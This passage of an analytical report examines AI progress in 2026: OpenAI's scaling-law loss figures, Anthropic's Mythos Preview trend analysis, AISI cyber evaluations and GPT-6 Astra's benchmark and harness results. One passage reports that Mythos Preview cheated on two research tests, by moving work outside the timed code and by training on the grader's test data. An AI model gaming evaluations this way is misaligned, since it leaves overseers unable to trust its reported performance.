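where C is compute and K is a constant. The 2022 exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give γ ≈ 0.154. If methods also improve, C stands for effective compute. For a fall in loss from L₁ to L₂, the required increase is

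C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

and 1/γ is about 6.5. The answer depends heavily on E, the irreducible loss. The Chinchilla value of 1.69 is no use here because it is higher than every loss OpenAI published, which is unsurprising given that the text and tokenizer are different. Pachocki states that the floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, as Mint's *Explained* reports. The values of E in the table below are therefore assumptions, chosen only to show how the answer changes.

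| Assumed irreducible loss | GPT-4 (0.91) to 0.76, with the 2022 exponents | The same fall, with the 2024 refit | GPT-4 to the internal model (0.732), with the 2022 exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6× | 5× | 9× |
| 0.5 | 19× | 13× | 41× |
| 0.6 | 74× | 41× | 260× |

If the floor is 0.7, the fall to 0.76 would require about 3,500 times the effective compute. The same two losses could therefore reflect a modest or an enormous increase in effective compute, depending on the floor.

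Hardware alone could account for the lower figures. Transformer reported an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and the newer H100 is about three times as powerful as that chip. If all 500,000 GPUs were H100s, running half of them for as long as GPT-4's training took would supply 30 times the compute used for GPT-4. But a 19-fold increase in effective compute could equally come from four times the compute and a method almost five times as efficient.

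Anthropic's disclosures show that better methods can matter a great deal. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had been so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. An outsider who inferred a matching rise in compute from Claude's falling loss would have greatly overestimated the compute used.

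GPT-4.5 is the only model in OpenAI's record that allows a rough check of the borrowed exponent. It probably had about ten times GPT-4's training compute. With a floor of 0.5, the formula predicts that a tenfold increase would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.79, but GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876. The shortfall could mean that the Chinchilla exponent doesn't apply to OpenAI's code. The change of tokenizer would also raise the measured loss, and OpenAI's staff had said that data was limiting them at that scale. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the curve it fitted, so the result does not establish that GPT-4.5 missed its forecast.

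Compute alone is unlikely to explain the whole record. With the floor still at 0.5, an exponent fitted to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 implies that reaching a loss of 0.76 would take about 180,000 times GPT-4's compute. The 5% tokenizer correction lowers that to under 1,000 times, which is still a very large increase. Unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient run, OpenAI must have changed something else between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, most likely its methods or data.

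A change in training data would also affect the calculation by changing E, the lowest loss that a model can reach on the test with the data it is trained on. Data that resemble OpenAI's code more closely would lower E. If E fell from 0.5 to 0.4 between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the implied increase in effective compute would drop from 19 times to just over two times, assuming that nothing else in the formula changed. The resemblance between the training data and the test therefore matters much more than the test's size.

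If the scaling law holds, the steeper decline in loss still means that growth in effective compute sped up. Had effective compute grown by the same factor every year, loss would have fallen more and more slowly as it approached the floor. With a floor of 0.5 and the 2022 exponents, METR's earlier slope corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and its later slope to a factor of about 22. A company that has just resumed scaling after a long pause could manage the faster rate for a while, but could hardly sustain it for several years through spending alone.

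To test the scaling law with this record, OpenAI would have to add each base model's compute, size and data, along with a forecast made in advance, like the one for GPT-4. Kaplan describes loss as useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, so developers evidently still find such regularities useful in their own work. Outsiders have not seen how accurate those forecasts were for the 2026 models.

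### Whether lower loss makes a model more useful

Pachocki argues that loss is a measure of intelligence because new abilities appeared as it fell. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, or working through a problem in written steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Below 0.8, he reports, OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki recalls solutions to long-standing questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

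He matched these abilities to losses after the fact. The mathematics case is the most striking, but it does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A newer model usually also has better post-training and more inference compute, and thezvi points out that lower loss and better mathematics could go together because everything was improving at once. A fairer comparison would give two base models with different losses the same post-training and thinking time.

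The older models show how weak the link between pretraining loss and capability can be. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scores come from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
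| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. It rose by another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Pachocki anticipated much of this, listing among the measure's limits that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. In his view, loss measures what a model could do if its developer drew out its abilities well. GPT-4.5 never received the reasoning training that o3 did, so its lower score is weak evidence against him. But users can only work with the finished model, and for them the post-training made a larger difference than the gap in loss.

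Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that occur in real text. The lower bound also has limits, since, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a good score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

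Anthropic's unreleased models offer some support for a closer link between loss and capability among recent systems. Across the three models from August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225, while AECI scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. Yet Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model Anthropic had released, had almost the same loss as the August model and scored 3.6 points more. METR found that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up in 2026 as much as the fall in loss, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability.

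The gains in ordinary work may have been smaller still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real research tasks inside OpenAI that its systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling fastest, that length grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied. Real tasks are messier than benchmark questions, and better prediction of the next token may not help a system overcome obstacles such as unclear instructions or missing information.

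Pachocki still expects further transformative abilities once models reach a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70. At METR's recent rate of decline, OpenAI would get from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. With the 2022 exponents, getting from 0.732 to 0.69 would take about twice the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, four times if it is 0.5 and twelve times if it is 0.6. Pachocki also expects progress to look slower as loss nears its unknown floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He does not know what the new abilities will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet, so his prediction is hard to check even if loss reaches that range on schedule.

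## Claude Mythos Preview: a large step or a step on the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partner organisations, because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, the model was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's releases through September kept that lead without clearly extending it, which fits a single step better than a lasting shift to a faster pace. Scores the company published in December make that conclusion less certain.

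### What Anthropic disclosed, and what the price suggests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, released two months earlier. Anthropic lists the kinds of data it used, including synthetic data, and mentions substantial post-training. It gives no parameter count, number of tokens or training compute, so outsiders cannot tell which of these it increased. It credits the gains it can identify to human research and withholds the details as sensitive.

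Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus models, which led some observers to guess that it was about five times as large. A model with five times the parameters does need about five times the computation to run, but a price also reflects the seller's profit margin, the supply of chips and the lack of a rival product. Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their running cost depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

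Anthropic's later prices show that price is only a loose guide to a model's ability, and probably to its size. Since June, the company has sold its top model as Fable for general use and as Mythos, with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 on typical work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for the November successors, and Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* gives the earlier price as $10. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model that matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. These models may have been smaller than their predecessors, but Anthropic may also have run them more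 efficiently or accepted a lower margin.

Mythos Preview's training compute would be uncertain even if its size were known. A model with five times the parameters needs five times the compute if the amount of data stays the same, and 25 times if the data grows in proportion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from spring 2026, quotes a guess of about 10^27 FLOP by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who based it on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. The post also mentions leaked information about a new tier of models, larger than Opus. According to the post, 10^27 FLOP is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, so the increase could have been ordinary for the field even if it was unusual for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish later said that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, without naming Mythos Preview. If it was one of them, Greenblatt's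 guess was at least ten times too high.

### Anthropic's own trend analysis

In the system card, Anthropic tested whether the pace of improvement had changed. It plotted its best models' scores on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's composite index, against the models' release dates. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, trying each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the meeting point. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the model chosen.

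The range is wide because so few models come after the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The steeper figure depends on a single interval, the 61 days between the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in which the score rose by about 8 points as read from Anthropic's chart. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The same 8 points would have implied a rate of about 150 points a year if the company had announced the model that day, and no acceleration if it had waited until August.

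The model's distance above the old trend line is a better measure, since it depends much less on where the break in the trend is placed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the figures from Anthropic's next system card. A line through the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

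Anthropic stressed that the error bars were large. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for the model, so few were useful for estimating its score, and a different reasonable selection could have made the jump look larger or smaller. Some of the research tasks in the same system card show that the gains were uneven.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
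| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |

On the robot task, Mythos Preview gained far more over Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.6 had gained over Opus 4.5. On the first task, it increased the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the previous model had doubled it. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating on two of these tests, by moving work outside the timed part of the code in one and by training on the grader's test data in the other. The company excluded the flagged runs.

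In May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, judged that the model was on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that much of its gain came from symbolic tools instead of pure scaling, according to Clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). His reading of the trend differs from Anthropic's, but the two are compatible. Epoch's public index covers models from all companies, and Anthropic's had been trailing on it, so a model could be far above Anthropic's own trend and still close to the industry's. A broad index also averages over many subjects, so a large gain in one of them has less effect on the overall score. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and also found a less impressive jump, although *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that at least one score in his chart does not match the published one.

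### The results in cybersecurity

The evidence for a large step is strongest in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models on self-contained security tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the length would be 2.8 times as long after a year, and at the faster rate almost 6 times.

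AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It gave every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so a larger token budget cannot explain the difference.

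AISI had good reason to be cautious. Its trend was based on few models, and its estimate of the doubling time had nearly halved in three months. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could therefore tell from the suite that the model was above the trend, but not how far above.

AISI also runs longer tests, including one with 32 steps, in which a model must carry out an entire simulated attack on a small, undefended network. In AISI's April evaluation, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that no AI system had completed the test before. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in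 3 of 10.

These samples are small. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including AISI's, into a broader measure. It found that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5. Much of the model's lead therefore appeared late in its development, and more likely came from further post-training than from a larger pretraining run.

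Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find new ones. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

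### Why completion rates can jump

A test that counts only completed tasks can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same chance of success, p, at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then p^32.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Raising the success rate at each step by eight percentage points takes the model from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time. The same calculation in reverse shows that a completion rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to 96.3% success at each step, and 6 in 10 to 98.4%. If an attempt ends at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3%. The three results that AISI reported for Anthropic's models could therefore come from per-step success rates that span only three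 percentage points.

This simple formula does not fit AISI's results exactly. With a 95.3% success rate per step, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attempts in ten, but Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The steps in a real task differ in difficulty, and Opus 4.6 may have got stuck on particular ones. The formula also doesn't account for a model noticing a mistake and trying again.

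Researchers argued over the same effect several years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score often creates the jump. A model gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right, so its score depends on its accuracy per token raised to the power of the answer's length. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth.

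Schaeffer's argument explains how a sharp rise can occur without a sudden change inside the model, but the rise can still matter in practice, because an attack or software migration that stops at step 31 fails as a whole. The threshold effect also doesn't explain everything about Mythos Preview. The model exceeded AISI's trend in task length, which already allows for steady exponential growth.

### Three explanations and the releases that followed

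An above-trend result could be due to chance or to a company catching up with its competitors. Epoch's finding that GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend makes pure chance less likely, at least in cybersecurity. If Mythos Preview's high score was luck, Anthropic's next models should fall back to the earlier trend. If Anthropic was catching up, its models should stay level with the best from other companies and then improve at the industry's usual pace.

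If Anthropic had made an unusually large, one-time increase in compute, its largest models would stay above the old trend line, because the company would have taken a later step early. They would not keep pulling away from the line, since Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months. Smaller models would stay near the line until better methods raised them as well.

If the rate of progress had permanently increased, the gap would keep widening. Progress of 28.8 points a year instead of 15.5 would widen it by about 5 points between April and 1 September. Progress of 67.4 points a year, the rate implied by Anthropic's steepest fit, would widen it by about 21.

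The table shows how Anthropic placed its later models relative to the trend before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.0 point above, within the error |
| Opus 4.8 | By June | On the trend |
| Mythos 5 | June | Above |
| Opus 5 | July | Above, at about the level of Mythos 5 |
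| Mythos 5.1 | September | Above, by a similar margin to other recent Mythos models |

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, so that model provides little evidence about the pace of later progress. Opus 5 provides more, because Anthropic called it the first Opus model above the trend. Whatever had raised Mythos Preview above the trend was therefore no longer limited to the company's most expensive models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably a "one-time event" that had moved the trend line upward without making later progress faster.

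The scores support that conclusion, though not strongly. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0 on the same version of the index, a rise of 2.5 points in twelve weeks. That is about 11 points a year, slightly slower than before Mythos Preview. However, Mythos 5.1's 95% interval, 158.2 to 169.0, is wide enough to include a score 5 points higher. The scores are therefore strong evidence against a fourfold acceleration but only weak evidence against a doubling. They are also equally consistent with catching up and with a one-time increase in compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1.

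The scores Anthropic published in December suggest a faster pace. Its unreleased models gained as many points between August and November 2026 as its Sonnet models gained in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored about 179.

That score is 17 points higher than Mythos 5.1's ten weeks earlier, but the two may not be comparable, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. Earlier recalculations had moved scores by only a point or two, so either this one changed the scale much more or Anthropic's models improved sharply again. If the scores are comparable, another large step followed the "one-time event", and Anthropic drew its September conclusion just before progress sped up again.

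## GPT-6 Astra: sudden rises on hard benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, came close to the maximum score on two of the hardest AI benchmarks. On one of them, ARC-AGI-3, the best model in March had scored 0.50%. The rises were sudden partly because of how percentage scores behave and how the tests changed, but Astra clearly improved on OpenAI's previous model in every like-for-like comparison. It also solved two of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with a fixed budget for each problem, while four other recent models solved none.

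### The scores and what changed between them

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. The score depends on whether a model succeeds and how many actions it needs, so a score of 30% does not mean the model solved 30% of the games.

The record score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March to 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July score, which Anthropic's model achieved. Astra then scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from ARC Prize's default harness, now called the Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

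The leading models of October and November all score near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These scores cannot be treated as a rise from 62.7%, because the list does not show which harness each model used and its 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra is the Provider Adapter score.

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder later reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, or 15 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps for testing. The record was 48% in May 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% in September.

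Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath between those last two results. Its audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It fixed 135 problems and removed twelve. Scores rose, which Digital Applied (2026) took as a strong sign that the errors had penalised correct answers. Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected set in June, so most of the rise from 48% to 97.6% came before Astra.

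The correction could explain much of that earlier part. As an extreme case, suppose 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors and each error caused Epoch AI to mark a correct answer wrong. No model could then have scored above 58% on the old set, and a score of 48% would have meant solving 83% of the sound problems. The true effect was probably smaller, but the May and September scores are not directly comparable. Later models could improve little on Astra's 97.6%, because on a set of this size that score means it missed one problem.

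### How the harness changes the score

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives a new request for each move. In the Standard harness, the software discards the model's reasoning between requests and passes on only the notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older parts instead of cutting them off. A model that has spent fifty moves testing ideas about the rules benefits from remembering which ideas failed, which probably explains much of the difference.

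ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
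| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

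OpenAI had already found a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 7.8% in the official harness, but 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every API user were fair if the company reported them and their cost.

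Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. Astra scored far higher than Sol in both. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's own features, Sol scored 38.3%, in a test OpenAI ran itself, and Astra scored 99.9%. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra.

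Even the Standard scores were not all measured in the same way. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Opus 5 only at high effort, the setting at which Astra scored 54.8%. There was also a dispute over whether the older interface that ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had.

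Specialised software had produced high scores months before Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported 63.1% from 18 May, when official scores were below 2%. That entry used the public demonstration games, which developers can study while building their software, so it does not show that a model from May could match Astra on unseen games. OpenClaw, an agent program that ARC Prize adapted for the test with memory and code tools, scored only 5.2% on the public games.

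### Why percentages exaggerate progress and then hide it

Suppose a test contains tasks of similar difficulty and a model's ability grows at a constant rate. The score barely moves at first because nearly every task is too hard. Once the model's ability approaches the typical difficulty, many tasks come within reach at about the same time, and the score climbs quickly. It then levels off because few unsolved tasks remain. Steady progress therefore traces an S-shaped curve, for which the usual formula is

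p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where p is the score as a fraction and x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. Solving for x gives the log-odds of the score:

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower scores have negative log-odds. The table shows a model that gains two units of ability at each step.

| Log-odds | Score | Gain since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
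| −5 | 0.7% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4 points |

The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), where p is the score. A small gain in ability therefore adds about 50 times as many percentage points at a score of 50% as at 0.5%.

The three main ARC-AGI-3 records are 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7%. The first rise took four months and the second took 41 days, so the pace more than tripled, from about 7 percentage points a month to 24. In log-odds, the records are −5.3, −0.84 and 0.52, and the pace changed little, from about 1.1 a month to about 1.0.

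Whether Astra counts as a step change depends on the scale used to project the earlier trend. Extending the rise from March to July as a straight line in percentage points predicts a score of 40% on 3 September, well below Astra's score. Extending it in log-odds predicts 66%, slightly above Astra's score. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but did not say what trend he was comparing it with.

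The log-odds calculation does not prove that progress was steady, because it uses three points from two developers and the rates change a lot when the records in between are added.

| Date in 2026 | Record holder | Score | Log-odds | Rise per month since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.5 | 1.4 |
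| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 3.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The official record also understated what some models could do. When Opus 5 came out, the record was still GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although ARC Prize put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Scores near zero cause a further problem, because tiny differences become large in log-odds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored a third of a percentage point lower, which is a full unit of log-odds, or about a month of the supposedly steady progress. Among OpenAI's models alone, the log-odds rise by 3.0 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 again to Astra. The match is striking, but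 the first rise starts near zero and spans the change of prompt.

Scores may also rise more steeply on ARC-AGI-3 than on most tests. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Because models play this efficiently, one insight can take a game from almost no credit to nearly full credit, much as a small gain in reliability can decide whether a long simulated cyberattack succeeds. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

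Near the maximum score, percentages don't show how much a model has improved. GPT-6.2 scores only 0.05 points more than GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and it would do so whether it were slightly or vastly better. Log-odds don't solve this problem, because a single question can change them greatly. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to log-odds of 3.7, but one more mistake would have lowered that to 3.0, and a perfect score would have made it infinite.

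ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, is saturated. Between June and November, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored exactly 98.5% on it, while their scores on the second test, ARC-AGI-2, ranged from 89.2% to 95.8%. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found the same contrast in data up to March. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a science test. A composite measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Astra scored 167, is less affected when scores on any one test rise suddenly or level off.

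### A harder test: 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September, was far from saturated. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. He chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult for the test. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends once it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. Nobody had solved any of the problems when Epoch AI built the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

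According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs for $218 and proved another about the prime factors of sums for $247.

Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, left this third solution out of the score because it went over the intended budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. At the correct prices, the solution cost $405.

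Astra's lead of two solved problems to none is unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, and it solved the graph problem in all six of its attempts and the prime-factor problem in all four. A model with the same ability would have been very unlikely to miss both problems, as each of the other four models did. The score alone could easily have been luck, because if Astra and one equally capable rival had produced two solutions between them, Astra would have had both about a quarter of the time.

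Spending more money helped a limited amount. Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once across all its attempts, some of which used larger budgets and different agent set-ups. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They included 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, which all failed.

The requirement for a formal proof probably lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but use up its budget before formalising it.

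Quanta Magazine reported that by August many mathematicians were describing a "phase transition" in AI's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's test supports the view that something new had happened, since only the newest model solved any problems. But success in the test was still rare, at about one problem in 34, and cost roughly $10,000 per solution.

A score of 3% could rise quickly because it is near the bottom of the S-curve, where ARC-AGI-3 scores were in the spring. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The total is not a benchmark score, because outside solutions did not have to meet Epoch AI's limits on cost and attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announced successes "a numerator without a denominator",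 since nobody outside a company knows how many problems it tried.

### What Astra can show about scaling

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits years of research and major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but Astra's benchmark scores do not show whether it did, since switching the harness raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change in training.

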